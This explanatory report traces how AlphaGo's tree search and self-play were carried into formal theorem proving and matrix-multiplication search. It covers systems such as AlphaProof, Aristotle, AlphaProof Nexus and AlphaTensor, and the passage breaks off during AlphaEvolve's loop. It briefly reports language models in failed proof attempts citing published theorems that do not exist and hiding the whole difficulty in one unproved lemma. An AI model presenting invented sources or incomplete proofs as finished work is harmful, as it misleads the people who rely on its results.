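# Can search systems like AlphaGo be extended to mathematics and engineering, and what would superhuman science mean for safety?

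## How AlphaGo works and what its search depends on

AlphaGo, a program DeepMind built to play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one in March 2016. It chose moves by searching through possible continuations of the game, using neural networks to estimate which moves were worth exploring and which positions were good. Proving a theorem can also be treated as a search, through possible steps of argument, and so can designing a better engine part or finding a useful molecule. How fast science could advance depends partly on whether AlphaGo's method can become superhuman at these tasks, meaning better than the best human experts. The answer also matters for safety, because a system that outperforms every expert may produce results that nobody can check, and some results could be misused to cause harm.

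Ten years after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis describes Move 37, a famous play from the second game, as the sign that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems (*From games to biology and beyond*, 2026). One startling move is weak evidence for such a large claim. Judging the claim requires knowing how AlphaGo found its moves and how much its success depended on features of Go.

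### A tree too large to search

Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. There are no dice and no hidden cards. In principle, then, a computer could work out the best move exactly, and Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, set out how. Call a board position s. The rules fix which moves a are legal in s, and they fix the position f(s, a) that follows each one. Only the end of the game brings a reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every position then has a true value v*(s), the result under perfect play by both sides:

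- if the game is over, v*(s) is the result for the player whose turn it would be;
- otherwise, v*(s) is the largest value of −v*(f(s, a)) among the legal moves a.

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player who has just moved.

The problem is the size of the calculation. The possible games form a tree whose root is the current position, with one branch for every legal move, further branches for every reply, and so on to the end of the game. The positions in the tree make up the search space, the set of states that a search could reach from a given start by the allowed moves. Go offers about 250 moves a turn for about 150 turns, which gives roughly 10^360 lines of play. Course notes from the University of Alberta compare that with the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80.

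Chess is also too large to search to the end. Chess programs looked some moves ahead and then scored the position with a formula written by experts, based on things like the pieces left and the safety of the king. Such a formula is a heuristic, a fallible estimate of which options are worth searching first. Nobody managed to write a good one for Go. From 2006, Go programs instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many partly random games from it and averaging the results. This got them to strong amateur level, where progress stalled. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), experts in 2016 still thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

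### Learning where to look

AlphaGo kept the tree search and replaced the hand-written heuristics with learned ones. A policy gives each legal move a probability, so the search can ignore most of the 250 branches. A value estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

DeepMind first trained the policy by imitation. The team took 30 million positions from an online Go server and trained a network to predict the move an expert had played in each. On test positions it had not seen, the network picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from other groups. The team then used reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding attempts that succeed. The network played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the team adjusted it to make the winner's moves more likely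 and the loser's less likely. The new version beat the purely imitative one in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, without looking any moves ahead.

The value network was harder to train. The team first trained it on complete human games, and it memorized them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could learn to recognize the game instead of judging the position. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the program play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on only one position from each. This changed the error to 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions.

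The network trained to imitate human experts guided AlphaGo's search better than the one trained further by reinforcement learning, even though it was a much weaker player. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because human experts spread their choices over several promising moves, while reinforcement learning narrows to a single best one.

### One search, step by step

Before each move, AlphaGo runs many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the search tree, taking the highest-scoring move at each point, until it reaches the edge of what earlier simulations have explored. There the program can add a new position to the tree, and the policy network assigns a probability to each legal move from it. The program then evaluates the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game, played to the end by a faster,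 cruder policy. Finally, it updates the visit count and average result of every move along the path. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

The score that steers the walk matters most here. The program takes the move with the largest

Q + c·P·√(total visits)/(1 + N)

Q is the average result so far of the simulations that went through the move, P is the probability the policy gave the move beforehand, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The total counts visits to all the moves available at that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores.

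Suppose a position has two candidate moves and 16 visits in total, so the square root of the visit count is 4. In this example, c is 1, a win counts as 1 and a loss counts as 0.

| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 × 4/11 ≈ 0.07 | about 0.62 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 × 4/7 ≈ 0.29 | about 0.79 |

Move A has the better results, but the search tries B next because the policy rates B highly and the search has visited it less. If B's average held at 0.50, the search would visit B eleven times in a row before going back to A. If the next two visits to B both returned 0 instead, its average would drop to 0.375 and the search would return to A immediately.

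The policy determines where the search looks first, and the search results gradually outweigh it. A mistaken policy usually only slows the search, but the delay can be long enough that a brilliant move with a prior probability of one in ten thousand may get no visit before time runs out. Later versions addressed this in training by mixing random noise into the probabilities at the root of the tree, so that any move might be tried.

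In DeepMind's own tournament, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In that match it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did in its match against Garry Kasparov.

### What the later versions threw away

AlphaGo started by learning from human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that they wanted to do without these games because human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems. This is true of an open problem in science almost by definition, since there is no expert solution to copy.

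*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. The team also dropped the quick games to the end and the hand-made descriptions of the board that AlphaGo had used, such as how many stones a move would capture. A single network now produced both policy and value, and it started with random settings, so its first games were nonsense.

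What took the place of the human games was self-play. In every position the program runs its search, and the visit counts give a set of move probabilities, π. Because the search looks ahead and the bare network does not, π is usually a better guide than the network's own probabilities, p. The program plays on to the end and records the result, z. Training then adjusts the network to make a single quantity as small as possible:

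(z − v)² − π·log p + a penalty on large weights

The first term is the error in the predicted result v. The second grows when the network gives low probability to moves that the search favored. The penalty discourages memorizing. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives better targets for training the network. In effect, the network learns to predict the search's results without searching.

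After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0. For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better but lost to AlphaGo Zero. Only late in training did AlphaGo Zero learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

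A longer training run of 40 days shows fairly directly how much of this strength comes from the network and how much from the search. The full program reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the program that beat Fan Hui. Learning from 29 million practice games was therefore enough to produce a strong player, and looking ahead during play added the other 2,130 points.

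Plaat explains why self-play works so well. Learners do best when examples run from easy to hard, but in most fields nobody can sort the examples that way. Self-play produces this order automatically because the opponent is always about as good as the player, so the problems start out trivial and get harder as fast as the player improves. He also warns that the training is delicate, that many settings have published values with no clear justification, and that other groups have found the results hard to reproduce.

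AlphaZero went further by removing what was specific to Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, ran one algorithm with almost the same settings on Go, chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. In chess, it passed Stockfish, a champion program that people had refined over decades, after four hours of training with 5,000 of Google's specialized chips generating games in parallel. It then lost none of 100 games to Stockfish, though it examined only 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Only the method was general, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well.

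### What Go supplies free of charge

By 2017, DeepMind had shown that human examples and expert heuristics were unnecessary, at least for board games. Every version still used some built-in knowledge of the game. Silver and colleagues listed what AlphaGo Zero used, starting with the rules. These are complete, because nothing outside them can affect who wins.

The rules also give a finite list of moves, which always includes the best move, however strange it is. A Go player can choose one of 361 points or pass, so the policy network needs only 362 outputs. AlphaZero used 4,672 outputs for chess and set the probabilities of illegal moves to zero.

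The search also depends on a simulator. In Go, the program finds the result of a move by applying the rules, which takes almost no time and never gives a wrong answer. AlphaGo Zero could reportedly run 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. To find out what happens in a reaction, a chemist generally has to do the experiment or rely on a model that may be wrong in exactly the cases the search explores.

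Each game ends with a definite result. Even in Go, the scoring rules people use are not well defined if play stops before the borders are settled, so the team trained with a stricter scoring rule and cut games off after 722 moves. A procedure like this is a checker, meaning any automatic way to determine whether a result is correct or how good it is. Millions of practice games are useful only if the checker gets the result right without a person looking.

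Last, Go lets a program train against itself, and because its opponent improves as it does, the curriculum runs from easy to hard. But the program learns only about positions that arise in self-play, and people have since beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into unusual ones.

DeepMind's programs used all five of these. Other methods may not need all five, because a field that lacks one may offer a decent substitute. The rest of this report covers which of the five mathematics, engineering and the experimental sciences have, and what researchers have used in place of the missing ones.

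### Proofs and language models as search

Mathematics is the natural place to start because proofs can be checked exactly. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small core program, verifies every step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a division of labor in which the AI explores and conjectures while Lean confirms the results. Lean proofs are usually built with tactics. Each tactic is one proof step that either closes the current goal or replaces it with new goals. For example, the induction tactic turns the goal of proving a statement for all whole numbers into two goals: prove it for 0, and prove that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1.

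Most mathematics exists only in ordinary language, so somebody must first translate it into a formal language such as Lean. This translation, called formalization, can introduce errors that Lean will not catch. Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but it cannot check that the statement is the one the mathematician intended.

Proving a theorem in Lean closely resembles playing a game. The positions are sets of open goals, the moves are tactics, and the search succeeds when no goals remain. Rute (2019), in *AI and theorem proving*, a series of posts by a former mathematician on a Lean forum, argued that AlphaZero's algorithm is less about playing games than about training an agent to search a tree. Proof-search systems such as DeepMind's AlphaProof build on that idea. Rute also noted differences from games. A theorem has no opponent, and many tactics need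 an argument, such as the name of an earlier theorem, so a large library of theorems enormously increases the number of possible moves.

Language models are another approach to the same problems. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, and it produces text by choosing one token after another. In AlphaGo's terms, it is a policy whose moves are tokens, and it can write anything that people can write down, including a Lean proof or an idea for an experiment. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a checker grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A reasoning model has learned in this way to work through a problem in writing before it answers. An agent is a model that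 acts over many steps with tools, for instance by running programs.

AlphaGo Zero and language models both learn from reward, but they get very different amounts of guidance from it. AlphaGo Zero's search provides a better set of probabilities to aim for at every move, while a language model trained in the simplest way gets one reward for a whole attempt. According to the notes for *Eric Jang*, a May 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast in which Jang rebuilds AlphaGo with modern tools, that attempt may run to more than 100,000 tokens, and training has to identify which of them affected the result.

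## The case for extending game search to proof

The most direct attempt to bring AlphaGo's method into mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. David Silver, lead author of the AlphaGo papers, and Demis Hassabis are both among its authors. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that AI systems that rely on human data usually can't guarantee their output is correct. Lean checks proofs automatically and accepts only valid ones, so a program can attempt millions of theorems and learn from its successes without a mathematician marking the work. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player by learning from games against itself rather than by copying experts. If proving works the same way, a program with enough practice should surpass the best mathematicians too.

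Extending game search to proof could benefit fields well beyond mathematics. The AI company Harmonic argues in *Aristotle* (2025), a paper on its own prover, that mathematical reasoning underlies most empirical sciences and is a serious bottleneck in many theoretical ones.

Lean has three of the five things that Go supplied. Its rules are complete, it computes the result of any step exactly, and a finished proof is a certain win, though failing to find a proof does not show that there is none. It lacks the other two, a finite list of moves and an opponent to practice against. Much of the work since 2018 has gone into finding substitutes for them.

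### A proof in four moves

For any two claims p and q, a Lean proof of "if p and q, then q and p" needs four tactics.

| Goal | Tactic | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| If p and q, then q and p | intro h | Lean assumes "p and q", names it h, and leaves the goal "q and p" |
| q and p | constructor | The goal splits into two: prove q, and prove p |
| q | exact h.2 | The second half of h is q, so this goal closes |
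| p | exact h.1 | The first half of h is p, so this goal closes |

A program has to find these moves among many bad ones. In the second row it might try "exact h", which Lean rejects immediately because h proves "p and q" and the goal is "q and p". It might also try "exfalso", a legal tactic that replaces the goal with proving a contradiction. No contradiction follows from h, so this branch can't lead to a proof, but Lean does not report that, and the program could keep adding steps below it forever.

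A proof search explores an AND/OR tree. Only one of the tactics tried on a goal has to work, but every subgoal that tactic creates has to be proved. A game tree is similar because a winning move must hold up against every reply, so the subgoals correspond to the opponent's replies. But *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) points out that in practice AlphaZero can concentrate on the replies its opponent is most likely to make, whereas a prover that skips any subgoal has not proved the theorem.

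Unlike Go players, provers can take moves back. Only the final proof counts, so a wrong step wastes nothing but computing time.

### Early provers that learned from their own attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues built rlCoP from a compact prover that works by contradiction. The prover adds the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and builds a tree of consequences until every branch contradicts itself. Each step that extends or closes a branch counts as a move. The team removed the prover's hand-designed search order, added Monte Carlo tree search, and trained a policy and a value function on the program's own attempts.

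They tested each version on 2,003 problems from a library of formal mathematics, with a limit of 200,000 steps per problem.

| Version | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Original prover, hand-designed search order | 876 |
| Stripped-down prover, random moves | 434 |
| Tree search without learning | 770 |
| Tree search with learned value, best of 20 rounds | 856 |
| Tree search with learned policy, best of 20 rounds | 1,087 |
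| Tree search with both, after 20 rounds | 1,235 |

Tree search alone did worse than the hand-designed order, and most of the gain came from the learned policy. The learned version, rlCoP, runs about four times fewer steps per second than the original, so comparing them by step count favors rlCoP. But the original proved only 1,034 problems even with 4 million steps each. rlCoP also beat its baseline by over 40% on problems outside its training set. Existing automatic provers could already prove all of these theorems, so the experiment showed that learning makes search more efficient, not that it can reach new mathematics.

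Moves in rlCoP came from a finite list, the statements given in the problem. A Lean tactic can contain any expression, including an intermediate claim that appears nowhere in the problem. In HyperTree Proof Search, Lample and colleagues, most of them at Meta, therefore had a language model write candidate tactics. Lean runs each one, and the tree keeps only those that work. Sampling tactics this way is a weaker substitute for a list of legal moves, because the sample may omit the best tactic, whereas the list of legal moves in Go always includes the best move. Lample and colleagues also note that if every sampled tactic fails, the search gets no information about where to look next.

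They also could not start from random settings as AlphaGo Zero did, because an untrained network would never write a valid tactic. So they first trained the model on human proofs of about 24,000 theorems in Lean and 35,000 in Metamath, an older formal language. The approach therefore depended on formal libraries, which until then only people had written.

With that start, the search proved 65.4% of a held-out set of Metamath theorems, compared with 56.5% for the previous best system. The team then let the program practice on the held-out statements, without their proofs, and the figure rose to 82.6%. Practice helped much less with Lean competition problems that the program had not practiced on. It proved 41.0% of those, compared with 36.6% for the earlier system. So the program was learning partly about particular theorems and only partly about proving in general. AlphaProof later made deliberate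 use of learning about particular theorems.

### How AlphaProof practices

AlphaProof combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. The model has already learned a good deal about mathematics and code, so it mostly needs a supply of problems.

People had written far too few problems in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that it started with about one million problems. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the paper, gives a total of 80 million formal statements, or roughly 80 for each original problem.

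AlphaProof can still learn from theorems that an automatic translator gets wrong, because it tries both to prove and to disprove each statement. A badly translated theorem is often false, and the model can learn from a verified disproof as well as from a proof. Each success improves the model a little, which helps it solve harder problems.

The large supply of problems replaces an opponent, provided the program practices on the right ones. The program earns no reward from theorems that are far too hard and eventually learns nothing more from easy ones. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. Its simple "matchmaker" makes the program practice less on theorems it has proved several times in a row and on those it has never proved, so most of the effort goes to problems at the edge of its ability. In Go, self-play matches difficulty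 to ability without a separate mechanism.

### How AlphaProof searches

To expand a goal, the policy generates several tactics, Lean runs them, and the program discards those that fail. The value estimates how many steps remain. Each tactic subtracts one point along its branch, so a finished proof's score is minus its depth, the number of tactics on its longest branch. The proof in the table uses four tactics, but its depth is three because the last two are on separate branches.

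The program also has to score a tactic that leaves several subgoals. AlphaProof uses the value of the hardest one, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the system's authors. Suppose a tactic leaves two subgoals that need an estimated 5 and 12 more steps. The pair has a value of −12, and the tactic itself adds one more step, which makes −13.

HyperTree Proof Search instead estimated the probability of proving a goal by multiplying the probabilities of its subgoals, so 0.9 and 0.5 gave 0.45. The choice matters most for proofs with many small parts. Ten subgoals with a 90% chance each multiply to only 35%, which makes a sensible plan look poor. Multiplying is also correct only if the subgoals are independent, which Lample and colleagues assumed for simplicity. AlphaProof's rule scores ten three-step subgoals no worse than a single one, which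 encourages the program to break problems up but ignores the total amount of work.

*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open prover based on AlphaProof's design. Its search favors the tactic with the least estimated work left, but when a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, it favors the hardest one. If that subgoal is impossible, the split is worthless, and it is better to find that out early. A Go program concentrates on the opponent's strongest reply for the same reason.

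AlphaProof also has an answer to the unlimited number of moves, which is to keep adding to the list. In REAP's version, the program samples new tactics at a state s as long as

M(s) ≤ C·N(s)^α

where N(s) is the number of visits to the state, M(s) is the number of times the program has consulted the model there, and C and α are constants. If C were 1 and α were 0.5, a state with 100 visits would have had about ten rounds of sampling. So a good tactic that is missing from the first round can still turn up later if the search keeps coming back. Nothing guarantees that it will.

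When AlphaProof faces one of the hardest problems, it trains further on millions of variants of that problem. It tries to prove or disprove them and learns from the results until it can solve the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. Some variants will be easier than the original, so the program gets exercises of graded difficulty related to a single theorem. This is the closest AlphaProof comes to having an opponent of the right strength. It also takes a lot of compute, since the program repeats the training for each hard problem.

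### Silver at the 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best high school students. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five students solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

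AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model, which suggests points and lines to add to the diagram, with a program that works out their consequences by fixed rules. It does not use Lean. For the contest problem, it added a point that created many pairs of similar triangles, and it finished 19 seconds after receiving the formal statement. It could solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 53% for its predecessor.

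Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist who helped mark the solutions, called one of the program's constructions "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

The comparison with human medalists is loose. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Still, the result answered an important doubt about the approach by showing that rewards from Lean were frequent enough to train a program that could solve a problem nearly every contestant had failed.

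AlphaProof needed enormous computing power for its Olympiad performance. Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof with less than a ten-thousandth as much. Given 16 attempts at each problem, NanoProof proved 50.8% of miniF2F, a standard set of olympiad and undergraduate problems. Much of AlphaProof's method therefore works with far less computing power, although NanoProof did not match its Olympiad performance.

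### Plans in ordinary language

Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. That year, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary language. Aristotle combines this kind of informal reasoning with formal proof search. A language model first writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas (smaller results that lead up to the theorem), and translates their statements into Lean. A tree search then tries to prove each lemma. If the theorem is still unproved, the model is given the list of proved lemmas and revises the rest.

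The search resembles AlphaProof's. It picks the most promising tactic and then the subgoal that looks hardest. It merges states that differ only superficially. It can also try to prove the negation of a goal, which lets it abandon false lemmas.

Harmonic also found other ways to cope with rare rewards. When Aristotle proves a theorem, Harmonic treats the subgoals inside the proof as separate theorems for training, so one success supplies many examples. For hard problems, the team retrains the model on its recent attempts at the problem and its lemmas. Before the Olympiad, the retrained model solved problems that it had previously failed to solve with the same search budget. Retraining was especially useful for new definitions, about which the formal library contains few theorems. This partly answers the worry about libraries, since a program can build some of the missing material as it works.

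In Aristotle, the plan for a proof comes from informal reasoning, and search fills in the details. This was also how Aristotle solved an open problem in January 2026, number 728 in a catalog of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle worked from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro, a general model from OpenAI. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, found everything through its own play.

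### AlphaProof Nexus and nine Erdős problems

DeepMind tested how much search contributes to research mathematics. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, built AlphaProof Nexus around Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model. In the basic version, the model writes a Lean proof, reads the error messages and revises repeatedly. A second version can also send unproved steps to AlphaProof. A third adds a shared pool of unfinished proofs to the basic version. Lean only checks whether a proof is complete, so other models rank the unfinished ones by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and new attempts build on the best. The full version has both AlphaProof and the shared pool.

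The full version attempted 353 Erdős problems that people had already stated in Lean and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

One of the nine, problem 125, shows how the model and the tree search work together. It concerns the sums formed by adding a whole number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, was whether these sums keep filling at least some fixed share of the whole numbers as one counts higher, and the answer is no. In one run, Gemini wrote an outline and AlphaProof proved every step except the central one. Gemini flagged that step as too large and broke it into smaller lemmas. AlphaProof then proved all the remaining goals in under three minutes.

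The team also tried the simpler versions on the nine solved problems, and the basic loop solved all nine. The team gives detailed costs for six problems. The full version was two to five times cheaper than the basic loop on two of them, including problem 125, and about twice as expensive on the other four. Those costs exclude AlphaProof's computing, about 27.5 hours on one of Google's AI chips, or $60, per problem, but including it would not change the comparison by more than the margin of error. AlphaProof's tree search on its own solved none of the nine, and neither did the basic loop when the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller models.

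This is strong evidence that most of the success came from the general model, but it has limits. The basic loop had 100 attempts at each problem, and the team did not run it on the 344 that the full version had failed, so it might have solved others. AlphaProof failed using tree search alone, without the days of training on variants that it used at the Olympiad.

Lean still mattered a lot. In many failed attempts, the model had moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma or relied on supposedly published theorems that did not exist. An expert would have had to catch these flaws in an informal proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues also found that the successes clustered in fields like combinatorics and number theory, where Lean's library is well developed and problems often break into manageable parts.

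### What tree search adds to a strong model

By late 2026 several groups had asked whether a capable model needs a search procedure around it. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop that gives a model good access to Lean and keeps it working until it succeeds or the money runs out. The model can look up theorems and test fragments of proof. After a failure, it continues from a summary of what it has learned. The software doesn't specify a search tree, a list of lemmas or a plan.

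AlphaProof had solved 50 of 100 research-level statements with known proofs. The loop also solved 50 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, for under 30 cents a problem, and it solved 78 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On five of the Erdős problems, a single long attempt with the same Gemini model that AlphaProof Nexus used succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121, compared with 76% at $317 for the full Nexus system.

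Problem 125 was the exception. All 16 of the loop's attempts timed out in Lean, while full Nexus solved it. One problem is limited evidence, but Nexus's extra components had already helped on this same problem.

The loop still searches, because within one long attempt a model can try an approach, give up on it and start another. A hand-written algorithm used to choose what to explore, and the model now does this in the text it generates.

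Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, got a different answer by searching with much larger moves. Each move in LEVER is a complete plan for a goal, which a language model writes and Lean checks, instead of a single tactic. The program estimates what each unproved lemma will cost in dollars and always works on the plan with the lowest expected bill. It adds the costs of the lemmas together, because it has to pay for all of them:

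- the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its lemmas;
- the cost of a goal is that of its cheapest plan, plus the cost of writing that plan.

The program corrects its estimates as it measures how much computation each plan takes. If a plan turns out to need a lot, the program can use the model to generate another.

Jain and colleagues tested LEVER on 80 fairly hard problems from PutnamBench, a Lean collection of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition, with a limit of $3 per problem. A strong agent using the same model in one long conversation solved 80% of them at an average cost of $1.44. LEVER solved 96% at an average cost of $0.95. The researchers attribute the gain to shorter conversations, since LEVER's model processes less than half as much text. Some of the benefit may therefore come from dividing up the work rather than from the value estimates that guide the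 search.

The two results are compatible if search mainly saves money. LEVER's search clearly helps on a tight budget, but with more to spend, simple loops solve nearly every problem in the collection. Moalla and colleagues' loop solved 670 of the 672 problems in single runs with GPT-5.5, and the last two after retries. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a public proving service, reports solving 670 with an open-weight model that had no special training for the task. Because models can already solve almost all of the collection, it can't be used to test whether search would let them solve problems they otherwise couldn't. Harder open problems can, but the evidence for search on those is mostly problem 125.

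Part of the explanation may be how long each move takes. Trying a move in Go takes almost no time, but in Eureka, generating text takes 86% of the running time and checking it in Lean takes 9%. When each move is slow to generate and already well considered, trying thousands of alternatives is a poor use of computing time.

Small models depend more on tree search, but it does not make up for their weakness. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in REAP proved 79.9% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts, but only 21 of 660 PutnamBench problems. Wang and colleagues found that as the model trained, its proofs needed fewer search decisions and each decision accomplished more, for instance by stating a useful intermediate claim and proving it in the same step. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learned to do part of what its search had done. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether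 tree search with small models can compete with large general models given the same computing power.

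## Searching for algorithms and engineering designs

Lean can check whether a proof is complete, but not whether one failed attempt was better than another. In engineering, a computer can often rank imperfect designs, for example by a program's running time or a chip's power draw, so a search can improve them gradually. The second part of the case for extending game search is therefore that search should eventually beat human engineers wherever a computer can score a design. The cleanest test so far is the old computer science problem of how to multiply two grids of numbers with as little work as possible.

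### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and neural networks, computer graphics and scientific computing all spend much of their time multiplying matrices. Take two 2×2 matrices, A and B, and number the entries of each from left to right and top to bottom. Their product C has the entries

- c1 = a1b1 + a2b3
- c2 = a1b2 + a2b4
- c3 = a3b1 + a4b3
- c4 = a3b2 + a4b4

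That is eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- m1 = (a1 + a4)(b1 + b4)
- m2 = (a3 + a4)b1
- m3 = a1(b2 − b4)
- m4 = a4(b3 − b1)
- m5 = (a1 + a2)b4
- m6 = (a3 − a1)(b1 + b2)
- m7 = (a2 − a4)(b3 + b4)

The entries of C are sums and differences of these products: c1 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7, c2 = m3 + m5, c3 = m2 + m4, and c4 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6. In c2, for example, the a1b4 terms from m3 and m5 cancel.

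Strassen's method saves one multiplication but adds many additions. This reduces the total work when the entries are themselves large matrices, because large matrices take much more computation to multiply than to add. A 4×4 matrix, for example, is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method needs seven products of blocks, and each of those needs seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64. Applying the method repeatedly to larger matrices reduces the number of operations for N×N matrices from about N^3 to about N^2.81.

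To search for such methods, a computer needs a way to represent them. A 4×4×4 table can describe the multiplication of two 2×2 matrices, A and B, to get C, with one cell for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. A cell holds 1 if the product of its entries from A and B is one of the terms added to give its entry of C, and 0 otherwise, so eight of the 64 cells hold a 1.

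Each of Strassen's products also fills a table of this kind. The product m1 combines a1 and a4 with b1 and b4 and goes into c1 and c4, so it puts a 1 in eight cells. Only two of those belong there, a1b1 in c1 and a4b4 in c4, and the other six products have to cancel the rest. In general, a single multiplication is given by three lists of weights: u for the entries of A, v for the entries of B, and w for the entries of C that receive the result. Its table is u⊗v⊗w, which has u_i·v_j·w_k in cell (i, j, k). A method with R multiplications is a way of writing the target table T as a sum of R such tables:

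T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R

*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) notes that, conversely, any way of multiplying two matrices with R multiplications gives a sum of R such tables. So finding a faster method means finding a shorter sum, and checking one takes only arithmetic. Finding the shortest sum is very hard, and nobody knows the minimum even for 3×3 matrices, where the best known method uses 23 multiplications.

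### AlphaTensor's one-player game

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog et al., 2022) turned this problem into a game for AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program based on AlphaZero. The game starts from the target table. On each move, AlphaTensor subtracts one table of the form u⊗v⊗w and loses one point. It finishes when it reaches a table of zeros. If it runs out of moves first, it loses further points according to how many more moves the remainder might need.

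Like Go, this game has complete rules, exact simulation and a definite result. But most interesting cases allow more than 10^12 moves at every step, so AlphaTensor samples moves from its policy network. The game also has no opponent. As a substitute, the team used the fact that building a table is easier than taking one apart. They generated random lists of moves, added them up, and trained the network to recover the moves from the sum. Training on these puzzles together with the real targets worked much better than training on either alone, even though the random tables look different from the real ones.

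For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a method that uses 47 multiplications, compared with 49 in Strassen's. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, because terms can cancel there that do not cancel in ordinary arithmetic. With ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. It didn't beat 49 for 4×4 matrices, but it found more than 14,000 different methods that match it, where people had known only Strassen's.

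DeepMind followed it in 2023 with AlphaDev, which played a similar game with machine instructions as moves. AlphaDev found slightly shorter routines for sorting a handful of numbers, and these became part of a widely used version of the standard C++ library.

### Evolving programs

AlphaTensor needed a game designed for one problem. FunSearch, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve need only a program to improve and a scorer. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop:

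1. A user writes a crude first program and a scorer that runs any program and returns a number.
2. The system picks some good programs from its database and shows them to a language model with their scores.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The scorer runs the new version, and the system puts the promising ones back in the database.

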